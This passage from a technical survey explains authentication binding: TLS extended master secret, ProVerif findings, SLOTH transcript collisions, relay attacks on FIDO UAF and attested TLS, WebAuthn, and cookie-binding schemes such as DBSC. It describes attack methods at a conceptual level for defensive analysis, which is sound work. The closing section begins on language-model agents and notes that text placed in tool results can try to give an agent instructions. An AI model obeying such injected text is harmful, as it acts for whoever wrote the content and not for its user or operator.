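Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues conclude that a binding value should be contributive, meaning that neither party can determine it alone. Mallory is a party to both connections and can make their binding values match if one party has enough control over them. In the RSA exchange, the client alone chooses the pre-master secret. With a small subgroup, the party that sends the bad number limits the result to a few possible values.

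Taken literally, this requirement is too weak. The old TLS master secret already included a nonce from each side, so neither side determined it alone, but Mallory could copy both nonces from one connection to the other. The value must also depend on something that Mallory can't copy without losing access to the keys. For example, Mallory could present Bob's certificate to Alice, but could not then decrypt the pre-master secret that Alice sends.

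The repair for TLS is the extended master secret, which Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, specified as RFC 7627. It replaces the two nonces with a hash of the handshake so far:

session hash = Hash(ClientHello || ... || ClientKeyExchange)

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

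The ClientKeyExchange message carries the client's half of the key exchange. By then the transcript includes the nonces, the chosen options, the certificates and any Diffie-Hellman parameters. Alice's transcript contains Mallory's certificate and Bob's contains his own, so the two master secrets differ. If both connections are later resumed, their Finished messages differ too, so tls-unique can again distinguish the connections.

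The hash stops at ClientKeyExchange so that software can compute the master secret immediately and erase the pre-master secret. It therefore leaves out the session ticket, which some servers send later for the client to present when it resumes the session. A middleman may be able to make a client store a ticket from a different session, although no attack using this was known when RFC 7627 was published.

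The extension works only if both sides support it, and Mallory can claim not to support it on either connection. RFC 7627 advises clients and servers to abandon the handshake in that case unless they need to work with older software. If they continue, they must not use the master secret for authentication in the application. A client that resumes a session without the extension must also disable tls-unique on that connection.

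TLS 1.3 doesn't need the extension because its keys already depend on the transcript. According to the RFC Editor, RFC 9846 made RFC 7627 and the TLS 1.2 specification obsolete, but it also contains new requirements for software that still uses TLS 1.2. A January 2026 draft, listed in IETF's *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts*, deprecates RSA key exchange and Diffie-Hellman modulo a prime in TLS 1.2, the two exchanges that the triple handshake attack used.

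For IKEv2, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed adding both public Diffie-Hellman numbers to the key derivation:

session key = KDF(g^xy mod p, g^x mod p, g^y mod p, Ni, Nr)

Ni and Nr are the nonces of the initiator and the responder. In the example with the prime 31, both sides still compute the shared secret 4. But Alice enters 17 and 2 as the public numbers, while Bob enters 2 and 14, so their session keys differ.

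Their proposal for SSH is a cumulative hash, in which the hash of each exchange includes the previous one:

H_0 = empty

H_i = Hash(log || server's public key || e || f || K || H_(i−1))

session key i = KDF(K, H_i)

Here log stands for the negotiation messages, and e and f are the two public Diffie-Hellman numbers. If Alice and Bob had different second exchanges, their values of H_2 differ, so their values of H_3 also differ and the third exchange fails. The session ID is no longer needed, because each hash depends on the first exchange.

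### What ProVerif found and proved

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tested the old and new designs with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can sometimes prove that none exists within its model. Their models allow any number of sessions, unlike the small system that Lowe's model checker searched.

The attacker in the models controls the network and holds some compromised credentials, which honest parties may also be using without knowing it. The models also give the attacker the session secrets once a session is complete. To represent small subgroups, the researchers added a "bad" Diffie-Hellman element that stays the same whatever secret a party raises it to:

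DHExp(bad element, y) = bad element

This exaggerates the attacker's power, because the two sides always get the same result, whereas a real attack would achieve this only with probability 1/k. An extra process checks for channel synchronization by searching the completed sessions for a client and a server that have the same binding value but different keys or credentials.

ProVerif reconstructed the triple handshake attack, which no automated analysis had done before. It found that the RSA exchange could give two connections the same master secret, and that Diffie-Hellman could too if Mallory supplied a bad group. When both sides checked their groups and public numbers, it found no such attack on Diffie-Hellman. It also found the attack on SCRAM after resumption.

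| Model | Compound authentication | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| TLS with SCRAM, old master secret | Attack found | 15.6 seconds |
| TLS with SCRAM, extended master secret | Proved | 21.6 seconds |
| SSH with repeated key exchanges | Attack found | 1.9 seconds |
| SSH with the cumulative hash | Proved | 0.6 seconds |

The SSH attack affects only the sequence of key exchanges. ProVerif proved that, even without the repair, the user's login was correctly bound to the first exchange, because SSH lets users log in only once, right after that exchange.

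The tool also found that an SSH client and server can finish an exchange with different keys. Mallory opens a connection to Bob and then passes off Alice's first exchange as a later exchange on that connection. Alice and Bob agree on K and H but have different session IDs, so they derive different keys. They discover the mismatch only when one can't decrypt the other's next message. The cumulative hash also prevents this mismatch.

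These proofs assume perfect cryptography. The models don't let an attacker guess even a short password, so they don't cover the offline guessing that SCRAM allows. They also leave out attacks that exploit the details of how TLS encrypts data, and cases where an honest party's credential is compromised partway through. Finally, they assume that two different inputs never hash to the same output, which matters when the binding value is itself a short hash.

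### SLOTH: collisions in short and weak hashes

TLS 1.2 and earlier versions cut the Finished message to 96 bits, and tls-unique is at most that long. *Transcript Collision Attacks* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016), which introduced the SLOTH family of attacks, showed that this is too short. Finding a message that matches a given 96-bit value takes about 2^96 attempts, but finding any two messages with the same value takes only about 2^48, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages.

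Mallory again runs one connection with Alice and another with an honest server, and knows the master secrets of both. Each handshake has a field that Mallory can fill with arbitrary data. With Alice, it is a name in Mallory's request for a certificate, since her client ignores names it doesn't recognize. With the server, it is the padding in a message about which application protocol to use. Mallory tries different contents for both fields until the two connections would produce the same Finished value, and then completes the handshakes. The attack works without resumption, and the extended master secret should not prevent it either, because Mallory takes part in both handshakes and can compute their master secrets.

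The researchers carried out the attack between an OpenSSL client and Google's main website. The search took 20 days on four graphics processors. They estimated that it would cost about $140 on Amazon's cloud service for TLS 1.1 and $200 for TLS 1.2. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost, because Alice's client has to wait while the search runs. The search can be split among any number of machines, but at the speed of that demonstration, finishing in one minute would have taken about 115,000 of the same processors, or roughly half as many with average luck.

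The weakness was the truncation, so a stronger hash function would not have helped. A 96-bit MAC is still adequate for its original purpose, which was to stop an outsider who doesn't know the key from forging a message. But a binding value has to be unique even when the attacker knows the keys to both connections.

Bhargavan and Leurent also attacked signatures over transcripts hashed with MD5, a weak hash function. Mallory controls part of both transcripts and can choose those parts so that the two hashes collide. Alice's signature, made for her connection to Mallory's server, is then also valid on Mallory's connection to the honest server. Many practitioners had thought MD5 was still safe inside handshakes because the nonces made transcripts unpredictable, so an attacker would have to match one given hash.

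This needs about 2^39 MD5 computations, which took an hour on a machine with 48 processor cores. Alice's software must allow signing with MD5, and the server must accept the signature. A standard Java client and server met these conditions by default, and the client would wait indefinitely for the handshake to finish.

Several software makers disabled MD5 signatures in response. Early drafts of TLS 1.3 had allowed these signatures, but the eighth draft deprecated them. The seventh draft had already stopped truncating the Finished message, so in TLS 1.3 the message is as long as the hash function's full output.

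## FIDO sign-in and browser sessions

TLS 1.3 provides sound binding values, but they protect a login only if the client includes one and the server requires the correct one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, writes standards for logging in without passwords. Its Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) supports several channel bindings but requires none of them. In *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025), Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit the missing requirement to log in with another person's device, and compared the flaw to the one in the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

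### How a UAF challenge ends up in another session

In UAF, an authenticator on Alice's phone keeps her secret keys and unlocks them with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. When Alice registers with a service, the authenticator creates a key pair for it, and the server stores the public key. A login then has three steps:

1. Server → client: appID, which identifies the service, and a random challenge
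2. Client → authenticator: fc = Hash(appID, challenge, facetID, tlsData)
3. Authenticator → client → server: a signature on fc, a nonce and a counter

Here facetID identifies the app or website that asked for the login. The channel binding goes in tlsData, which can be empty.

Suppose Alice logs in to Mallory's server. Mallory starts a login at Alice's bank, receives the bank's challenge and sends it to Alice. The challenge doesn't identify the session it came from, so Alice's authenticator signs it. Mallory forwards the signature, and the bank accepts Mallory as Alice. In the same way, Mallory can register Alice's authenticator with a service without her knowledge.

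Alice's client checks who is asking by downloading a list of trusted apps and sites from the address in appID and refusing any others. Mallory must therefore control or impersonate an app or site on the bank's list, perhaps by taking over one of the bank's subdomains. Golaszewski and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Pereira's group found that U2F, a related FIDO protocol, met its authentication goals if the client verified appID. Golaszewski's group considers appID a poor value to rely on because it is public and an attacker may be able to spoof it. The two groups differ mainly in how much control over the bank's names they assume the attacker has.

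Channel binding could expose the relay even when Mallory passes the appID check. Golaszewski and colleagues name three weaknesses in how UAF uses it:

1. Binding is optional, so a certified product can leave tlsData empty.
2. The server may accept a wrong binding.
3. The binding identifies an endpoint and not a session.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO UAF Protocol v1.2* (2020) allows but does not require the server to reject a login whose channel binding it can't verify (the server "MAY reject" it). RFC 5056 is similarly lenient, but a UAF login produces no session key to fall back on.

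FIDO's UAF standard can identify the server by its certificate or a hash of the certificate, or the client by a long-lived key through Channel ID or Token Binding. It also has a field for tls-unique, which it deprecates as broken. It doesn't support tls-exporter, which identifies a single connection rather than an endpoint.

### What the models found

An earlier formal analysis of UAF had represented the binding as a unique name for each TLS channel, which is stronger than any binding UAF offers. Golaszewski and colleagues modelled the actual bindings with CPSA, the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. CPSA takes one party's view of a protocol run and searches for every essentially different way the rest of the run could have happened, and if the search finishes, it has found them all.

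The models covered registration and login over TLS 1.2, with either RSA or Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and over TLS 1.3. The client and server had to agree on the TLS session, the server's identity, appID and the challenge, and each completed run on one side had to match exactly one on the other. This always held from the client's point of view. From the server's, the results were the same for registration and login:

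| Binding | TLS 1.2, RSA | TLS 1.2, Diffie-Hellman | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack found | Attack found | Attack found |
| Channel ID or Token Binding | Attack found | Attack found | Not modelled |
| Server certificate or its hash | Attack found | Proved | Not modelled |
| tls-exporter | Not modelled | Not modelled | Proved |

Some of these attacks need more than a relay. In the models, the server can't assume that the client's Channel ID or Token Binding key is secret, or that the client uses it in only one session. If Alice's key is secret, Mallory can't use it on a connection to the bank, and the bank can detect an ordinary relay by comparing keys. In the RSA models, Mallory may likewise have learned a client's pre-master secret.

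The proofs for certificate bindings also make the third weakness look less serious than the other two. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a possible attack on a customer with two open sessions at an investment bank, in which Mallory swaps the challenges so that two trades go through in the wrong order. They acknowledge that Mallory would also have to get around the authenticator's counter. With Diffie-Hellman, the challenges travel inside connections that Mallory can't read or alter, and CPSA found no such attack.

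### The attack on eBay's server

The researchers tested the attack on eBay's open-source UAF server, which is FIDO-certified but lacks channel binding. They wrote a simple client with dummy authenticators and a malicious server that relayed messages between the client and eBay's server. In the first phase, the malicious server relayed a registration, so that eBay's server recorded the honest user's authenticator as the attacker's. In the second, it relayed a login challenge to the same authenticator and used the response to log in.

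The demonstration assumed that the user chose to connect to the attacker and that the attacker controlled a subdomain of the legitimate server. UAF registration also normally follows a login by an older method, such as a password, so registering Alice's device to her existing account would require getting past that login. eBay's software checked the authenticator's signature but did not check the signed parameters, so it would have missed a wrong binding even if the client had sent one.

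The researchers notified the software's maintainers in August 2023 and got no reply. eBay appears to have abandoned the project. FIDO's website listed 508 certified UAF implementations in September 2025, but the demonstration can't show how many of them omit channel binding.

For applications where a relay would do serious harm, Golaszewski and colleagues recommend making binding mandatory and refusing any binding that the server can't verify. They also recommend using tls-exporter with TLS 1.3, the repair they verified with CPSA, and advise against binding to TLS 1.2 connections that use RSA key exchange.

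### Why FIDO made binding optional

The FIDO Alliance explained in a technical note that Token Binding was optional mostly because its specification wasn't finished and adoption had only begun. Golaszewski and colleagues quote a related note, which adds that some platforms supported neither Token Binding nor Channel ID, and that enforcing a binding might not make sense even on platforms that supported one.

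The UAF standard lists practical obstacles to channel binding. One login may use several TLS connections, and load balancers cause the same problem as they do for Extended Protection in Windows. Many companies and military networks also run proxies that decrypt and inspect their users' traffic, so the client sees the proxy's certificate instead of the server's.

The server can't distinguish inspection from an attack if the client sends only a hash of that certificate, so the standard allows the client to send the whole certificate. A certificate with the right name but an unusual issuer probably belongs to a company's proxy, while a different name almost certainly means that someone is forwarding the login. But a server that accepts unusual issuers may also accept a proxy that Mallory runs. Golaszewski and colleagues describe FIDO's choice as a conscious tradeoff that made it easier to replace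 passwords, and think that a lasting solution needs bindings designed to work through proxies.

### WebAuthn and the signed origin

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, defends against most phishing without relying on information about the TLS connection. The World Wide Web Consortium published the current version on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. When a site asks for a login, the browser creates a record that includes the server's challenge and the page's origin (its protocol, host name and port, as in "https://bank.example"). The authenticator signs data that includes a hash of this record.

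Suppose Mallory lures Alice to bank-login.example, which looks like her bank's site:

1. Mallory gets a challenge from the real bank and passes it to Alice's browser.
2. The browser records the challenge and the origin "https://bank-login.example", and the authenticator signs.
3. Mallory forwards the signed record. The bank finds the wrong origin in it and refuses the login.

Mallory can't correct the origin without invalidating the signature. The login usually stops earlier, because the browser won't let a site use a passkey that Alice registered for an unrelated domain. Alice doesn't have to notice the false address, and she has no code to type into the wrong page.

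The origin serves the same purpose as the name that Lowe added to the Needham-Schroeder protocol. It is also easier to deploy than a channel binding because it stays the same when the bank changes its certificate, adds a load balancer or receives a connection through a company's proxy.

For the same reason, the signed origin can't expose an attacker who uses the bank's real domain name. The FIDO Alliance's note on Token Binding describes an attacker who hijacks the domain name system (DNS) and also obtains a valid certificate for the site. The browser then records the correct origin, and a relay succeeds. A unique channel binding would detect the relay. The attacker at jabber.ru held such certificates. A server must also check the whole origin, including any subdomain. A server that verified only the signature, as eBay's did, would gain no protection from the signed origin.

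### Stealing the session after login

Even after a perfectly secure login, an attacker can steal the user's session. The server usually sends the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser returns with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The cookie is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever presents it. Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that a thief with the cookie doesn't need to phish the user or defeat a passkey.

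Malware, a malicious script on the page or a stray database backup can expose the cookie, and Balliauw (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, notes that a stolen cookie may keep working for weeks. Programs called infostealers collect cookies from infected computers, and criminals trade the access those cookies provide. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, write that software alone can't reliably prevent this theft on any operating system, because malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

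An exporter value alone can't solve this, because a session outlasts any one TLS connection. If the server tied the cookie to a single connection, the user would have to log in again whenever the browser opened another. The schemes below instead tie the cookie or token to a secret key that the client keeps, and require the client to prove periodically that it still has the key.

### Channel ID and Token Binding

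Google's first scheme was Channel ID. Chrome kept a separate key for each site until the user cleared that site's data, and it proved possession of the key on every TLS connection to a server that supported the feature (Harper, 2018). The server could tie a cookie to that key and refuse the cookie on connections made without it. Harper's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* proposed removing Channel ID in March 2018.

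Its successor was Token Binding, which the IETF published in October 2018. *Token Binding over HTTP* (Popov, Nystroem and colleagues, 2018) specifies how to use it with cookies and other tokens. The client again has a long-lived key pair for each server. It signs a value exported from the current TLS connection, and the server puts an identifier of the public key into the cookie. To use a stolen cookie, a thief would need the victim's secret key to sign the value exported from the thief's own connection. Like tls-exporter, the signature also exposes a middleman with a valid certificate.

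Chrome had included Token Binding for over two years, but only as an experiment that was off by default. In August 2018, Harper (2018), in *Intent to Remove*, announced that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, planned to delete the code. According to the notice, the security benefit did not justify the engineering and maintenance work, given the low adoption and the risk of breaking websites. An earlier version of Microsoft's Edge browser supported Token Binding, but the current one uses Chromium's code. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, declined a proposal from Tan (2018), in *[WebAuthN] Add token binding ID into CollectedClientData*, to include Token Binding in WebAuthn. WebAuthn dropped it in Level 3.

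The reference page *Token Binding* wrongly says that Chrome and Firefox shipped the feature. It more plausibly attributes the feature's failure to its need for support in the TLS layer, which was fragile wherever a proxy or load balancer stood between the browser and the application. The UAF standard lists the same obstacles. UAF 1.2, released in October 2020, still offered both client-key bindings more than two years after Chrome had announced the removal of each.

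### Proof with every request: DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, moves the proof out of TLS and into the application's own messages. It became an internet standard, RFC 9449, in 2023. It protects access tokens, which apps (and now language-model agents) present to services when they act for a user. The authorization server issues a token that contains a hash of the client's public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a new signature:

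proof = sign(HTTP method, URL, time, unique number, hash of the token)

The service checks that the signature was made with the key named in the token, and that the signed method and URL match the request. A thief with only the token can't produce the signature. A malicious service that receives a request can't forward it to another service, because the signed URL wouldn't match.

Like WebAuthn's origin, though, the URL doesn't identify the connection. A middleman with a valid certificate for the service's own name can pass on the token and proof together. DPoP also leaves key storage to the client, so malware may be able to steal the key along with the token. But DPoP needs no new feature in browsers or TLS software, so each application and the services it uses can adopt it on their own.

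### Proof with every refresh: Device Bound Session Credentials

Google's current answer to cookie theft is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a draft web standard that it designed with Microsoft. After Alice logs in, her browser and the site do the following:

1. The browser creates a new key pair in the computer's security hardware, which doesn't allow anyone to copy out the secret key, and gives the site the public key.
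2. The site sets a session cookie that expires soon, perhaps after ten minutes.
3. When it expires, the browser proves that it still has the secret key, and the site issues another short-lived cookie.

Ordinary requests carry only the cookie, as before. Each site needs one new address for registering keys and another for refreshing cookies, but the rest of its code can stay the same. The key is different for every session, so sites can't use it to track someone.

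In exchange, the cookie remains a bearer token until it expires, so a thief in the example above could use it for up to ten minutes. Malware that stays on Alice's computer may also be able to use her session from there, although it can't take the key elsewhere.

Google announced DBSC in April 2024 and has since released it in stages. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives Chrome 145 as the first version to include DBSC, while Ackerman and colleagues give Chrome 146 in their April 2026 announcement. By late May it was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). In August, *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Google had extended it to Macs.

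The best figures from outside Google come from Report URI, a web security service. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) describes raising the share of logins offered DBSC from 1% on 25 July to 100% on 1 September. Later in September, 67.7% of active sessions were using it. In the rest, the browser had not responded to the offer. Most of the service's users are developers and security professionals, so the share could be very different elsewhere. Balliauw wrote, also in September, that DBSC still worked only in Chrome with an experimental setting turned on, but a share this high is hard to explain if users had to turn DBSC on themselves.

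Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure.

| Scheme | What the cookie or token depends on | When the client proves it has the key | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel ID | A key for each site | On each TLS connection | Abandoned |
| Token Binding | A key for each server, which also signs a value from the connection | On each TLS connection | Abandoned by the major browsers |
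| DPoP | A key that the application holds | With each request | A standard that applications can adopt individually |
| DBSC | A key in the device's hardware, new for each session | When the cookie needs renewal | In Chrome on Windows, with a staged release on Macs |

DBSC does not make a weak login secure. If Mallory relays Alice's password and one-time code to a site, Mallory's browser receives the session and registers its own key, so DBSC ties the stolen session to Mallory's computer. A passkey prevents this attack when Mallory uses a look-alike site. Google is also working on letting sites bind a session to a key they already trust, such as one in a hardware security key, instead of a key the browser creates at login.

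## Remote attestation over TLS

Device Bound Session Credentials help a website recognize a user's computer, whereas remote attestation usually lets a user check what software a server is running. A company that rents out servers can normally read everything in the servers' memory. Some processors can isolate and encrypt part of the memory so that, in principle, the machine's owner can't read it. This protected area, called a trusted execution environment, can hold an entire virtual machine. A prominent use is running AI models on private data.

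To show a client what is running inside, the hardware signs a statement called evidence:

evidence = sign(AK, m || report data)

AK is an attestation key that the hardware holds and its manufacturer certifies. The measurements, m, include hashes of the software in the protected area, and that software sets the report data. The client checks the signature and compares m with the values for software it trusts. An ordinary TLS certificate can't replace this check because it authenticates a server's network name but not its software or hardware (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*).

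Attestation evidence doesn't by itself show which machine is at the other end of a connection. Suppose Alice connects to Mallory's ordinary server and asks for evidence that includes a fresh nonce. Mallory passes the nonce to a genuine protected machine and returns the evidence that machine produces. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, but Alice is about to send her data to Mallory. Attested TLS is a family of protocols meant to prevent this by tying the evidence to the TLS connection.

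### Evidence in place of a certificate

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's RA-TLS, in which the protected machine creates a TLS key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report data of its attestation evidence. The machine places the evidence in a self-signed certificate and signs the handshake with the private key. An attacker can copy the evidence but can't produce that signature without the private key. A draft IETF standard used the same method and added a nonce from the client to the evidence.

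*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses both designs and finds that neither verifies the server's identity. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) describes the models, which the group tested with ProVerif. In these models, the server produces evidence and the client checks it. The attacker controls the network and may also learn the attestation key, the TLS keys or both. The models assume that the client knows the correct measurements and the manufacturer's public keys. Most of the goals exclude cases where the attacker has a relevant key.

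| Goal | RA-TLS | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Met | Met |
| The evidence is fresh | Failed | Met |
| The attacker doesn't know the connection's keys | Met | Met |
| The client has reached the intended server | Failed | Failed |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Failed | Failed |
| Both sides agree on all parameters | Failed | Failed |

The designs failed to authenticate the server even with perfect attestation and no stolen keys. In a message to the TLS mailing list, Sardar explains that they replaced the usual certificate with evidence when they should have used both. The measurements don't include the server's name. If Alice wants to reach her bank, Mallory can divert her connection to any protected machine that runs the same software, and that machine's evidence will pass verification. This diversion attack exploits the same omission as Lowe's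 attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

The attack may do Alice little harm if the other machine really runs the same software and keeps her data from its operator. It is more serious if Mallory has extracted the attestation key from a protected machine, because Mallory can then run any software and sign the measurements that Alice expects. A key from any one machine in the world is enough until the manufacturer revokes its certificate, and a dishonest cloud company has no reason to report the theft.

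The fix is to require an ordinary certificate as well as attestation evidence, so that an attacker must compromise the bank's own machine. This is awkward in TLS 1.3 because its CertificateVerify message proves possession of only one key. Sardar's group tested five ways around this limitation, including a second CertificateVerify message, and all five restored server authentication. Only one also tied the evidence to the connection's Diffie-Hellman secret, and none tied it to the keys that encrypt application data.

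### Relaying evidence with a stolen TLS key

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report a further problem. They started from a model in which the diversion attack no longer worked and found that relay attacks remained. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe how such an attack works when one key both authenticates the server and appears in its evidence:

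1. Mallory obtains a copy of the key that the protected server uses to sign TLS handshakes.
2. Alice connects to Mallory and sends a nonce.
3. Mallory passes the nonce to the real server and gets fresh evidence for the stolen key.
4. Mallory carries out a new key exchange with Alice, signs it with the stolen key and presents the evidence.
5. Alice sends her data. Mallory reads it and forwards it to the real server, so Alice gets the answers she expects.

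Attestation adds no protection here, because the evidence is bound to the same signing key that Mallory has stolen. It was supposed to be a second barrier in case that key leaked.

The key can leak without anyone touching the hardware. Software in the virtual machine usually generates the key, and on AMD's processors the hardware signs the report data without interpreting it. The attestation evidence therefore doesn't show that the key was random or that nobody else has it. Sardar and Dubeyko's group gives the example of cloned machines generating the same keys. The group also cites a flaw in some AMD processors that could return poor random numbers while reporting success, but doesn't claim that this broke any attested TLS product.

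The group tested seven choices of report data. Four were single values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and an early exporter, which TLS can derive before the key exchange finishes. The other three combined these values. None of the seven tied the evidence to the application keys. Such a tie may be impossible for evidence sent during the handshake, because the application keys depend on a transcript that already includes the evidence.

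Cocos AI, one of the affected projects, published the flaw in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as affected. Sardar has an interest in the result, as an author of a competing design that sends evidence after the handshake. But Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and a third vendor, Privasys, have each published advisories confirming relay or binding flaws. In September the group still described Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed only Contrast versions before 1.16.0 as vulnerable.

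### What the evidence can be bound to

The table compares what happens if Mallory has stolen the server's TLS signing key but can't forge evidence.

| What the evidence covers | Example | Result of a relay |
|---|---|---|
| The client's nonce | Plain remote attestation | Succeeds, even without the stolen key |
| The server's TLS signing key, with or without a nonce | RA-TLS, the IETF draft | Succeeds |
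| The server's ephemeral key share | TLSLatch | Fails, if the server's software is trustworthy |
| An exporter value after the handshake | Exported authenticators | Should fail, but formal analysis is unfinished |

*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) presents the last design. The client and server first complete a normal handshake with an ordinary certificate. The client then requests attestation with a nonce, and the server replies with a second set of authentication messages that carries the evidence. These messages depend on exporter values, which differ between the two connections in a relay. The client can repeat the request later to check whether the software has changed.

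However, the connection is ready for use before the client has checked the evidence. According to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how the design would stop an application from sending data too early, and doubted that formal analysis would cover this.

### TLSLatch

Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch holds back the client's data until the check is complete. It binds the evidence to Y, the Diffie-Hellman number that the server sends in ServerHello:

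b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

H is a hash function, and Encode combines its inputs so that different sets of inputs always give different results. The tag marks Y as the server's number, not the client's, and the group identifies the Diffie-Hellman parameters. The server's report data contains b. The client computes b from the ServerHello it received and compares it with the value in the report data.

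Suppose the server's secret is 15 and it sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. If Mallory substitutes 5^3 mod 23 = 10, the b that Alice computes from 10 doesn't match the evidence, which covers 19. If Mallory forwards 19, the check passes, but Mallory can't compute the connection's keys without knowing the secret. A stolen signing key doesn't help, because the server picks a new secret for each connection.

Y is public, so anyone can compute b for any Y. The binding works only if the protected machine refuses to attest a Y that isn't its own. An observer program on the server ensures this by watching outgoing handshakes and matching each Y to an open local connection. It never accepts a Y that someone else supplies. On the client, a second program lets ClientHello through and holds everything after it until the evidence passes verification.

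The client therefore has to trust more than the processor:

- The observer must attest only numbers that a local TLS connection is using.
- The operating system and TLS library must generate a fresh secret each time, reject bad numbers from the other side and keep the keys inside the protected machine.
- No machine that the client would accept may reveal users' requests to Mallory.
- The client's own software must hold back the data until both the evidence and the TLS handshake have passed.

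Under these assumptions and the usual cryptographic ones, Gu and colleagues prove that the stolen signing key alone is nearly useless to Mallory. If Alice sends a random ℓ-bit secret, Mallory recovers it with probability at most 2^(−ℓ) plus a negligible amount. Gu and colleagues add that watching packets doesn't prove that the keys stay inside the machine, so that remains an assumption about the software.

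Sardar and Dubeyko's group argues that the binding must include a shared secret to prevent relays. TLSLatch doesn't need one because it relies on the observer to check where Y came from. Its proof is a written argument, whereas an automated tool found the attacks on the other designs.

TLSLatch needs no changes to applications or TLS libraries. In tests it added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a small request. The hardware took about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each piece of evidence, which limited the server to roughly 270 new connections per second. A batch mode handled over ten times as many, but it confirmed connections only seconds later, after the client might already have sent its data. The proof excludes resumed sessions and data sent before the handshake finishes, so operators must disable both to get its guarantee.

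### If the hardware's own key leaks

All of these designs fail if Mallory can sign evidence with a stolen attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. On Intel's processors, such attacks can expose the attestation key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported another attack in September, using a device that drops the processor's writes to memory. The device takes minutes to install and lets an attacker forge evidence on TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines.

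Sakurai's answer is to prove whose premises the machine stands in, on the assumption that Mallory can't open a server in a well-guarded data centre:

1. The organization that manages the machine reads the processor's unique chip ID from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. The organization issues a certificate for that chip ID.
3. The client checks the evidence as usual and then checks that its chip ID matches the one in the organization's certificate.

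An attestation key taken from Mallory's own machine fails the extra check because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different chip ID. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's technologies. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors, while Sakurai's also covers AMD and Arm processors.

Sakurai argues that this also mitigates diversion and relay attacks, assuming that TLS keys leak only through physical attacks. Sardar and Dubeyko contradict that assumption with examples of predictable keys. A cloud company's certificate also covers machines rented by many customers, so an ordinary TLS certificate is still needed to distinguish the bank's server from another customer's server with the same software.

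A machine's location also gives no protection against whoever runs it. The software-only attack in *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, read protected memory and forge valid evidence on AMD's SEV-SNP. If an attacker controlled the hypervisor in a trusted data centre, the forged evidence could carry a chip ID that the organization had endorsed. Confidential computing was meant to spare customers from trusting the cloud company, and TEE Anchor brings back part of that trust. In practice, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) observe in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, deployments already relied on trusted cloud providers because protected virtual machines were not designed to withstand physical attacks.

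### Standardization at the IETF

The IETF has a working group for attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that binds evidence to a TLS 1.3 connection and works alongside ordinary server authentication. The standard may use TLS extensions and exporters but may not change the existing handshake messages or the key schedule. The charter also calls for formal analysis during development.

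The draft that failed the formal analysis was withdrawn in July 2026. As of late September, the working group had adopted only one document, a list of use cases and security goals, according to the IETF. The exported-authenticator design and a revised proposal for attestation during the handshake were still individual drafts. Sardar and Dubeyko's group says the revised proposal remains open to relay attacks because its binding contains no shared secret. The proposal also adds attestation after the handshake, which the group thinks may stop the relays but would make attestation during the handshake unnecessary.

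## Source labels inside a language model

Remote attestation can show Alice which software a server is running. If that software is a language model working with her private data, attestation doesn't show whose instructions the model will follow. A language model reads text and generates more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn the model into an agent, a surrounding program lets it call tools, such as a browser or an email account, and feeds the results back to the model as text. Anyone who can put text into those results can try to give the agent instructions.

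### What goes into an agent's context

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize a web page. The program joins several pieces of text into one sequence, the context:

1. the system prompt, which contains the operator's rules
2. Alice's request
3. the model's reasoning and its call to the browser
4. the web page

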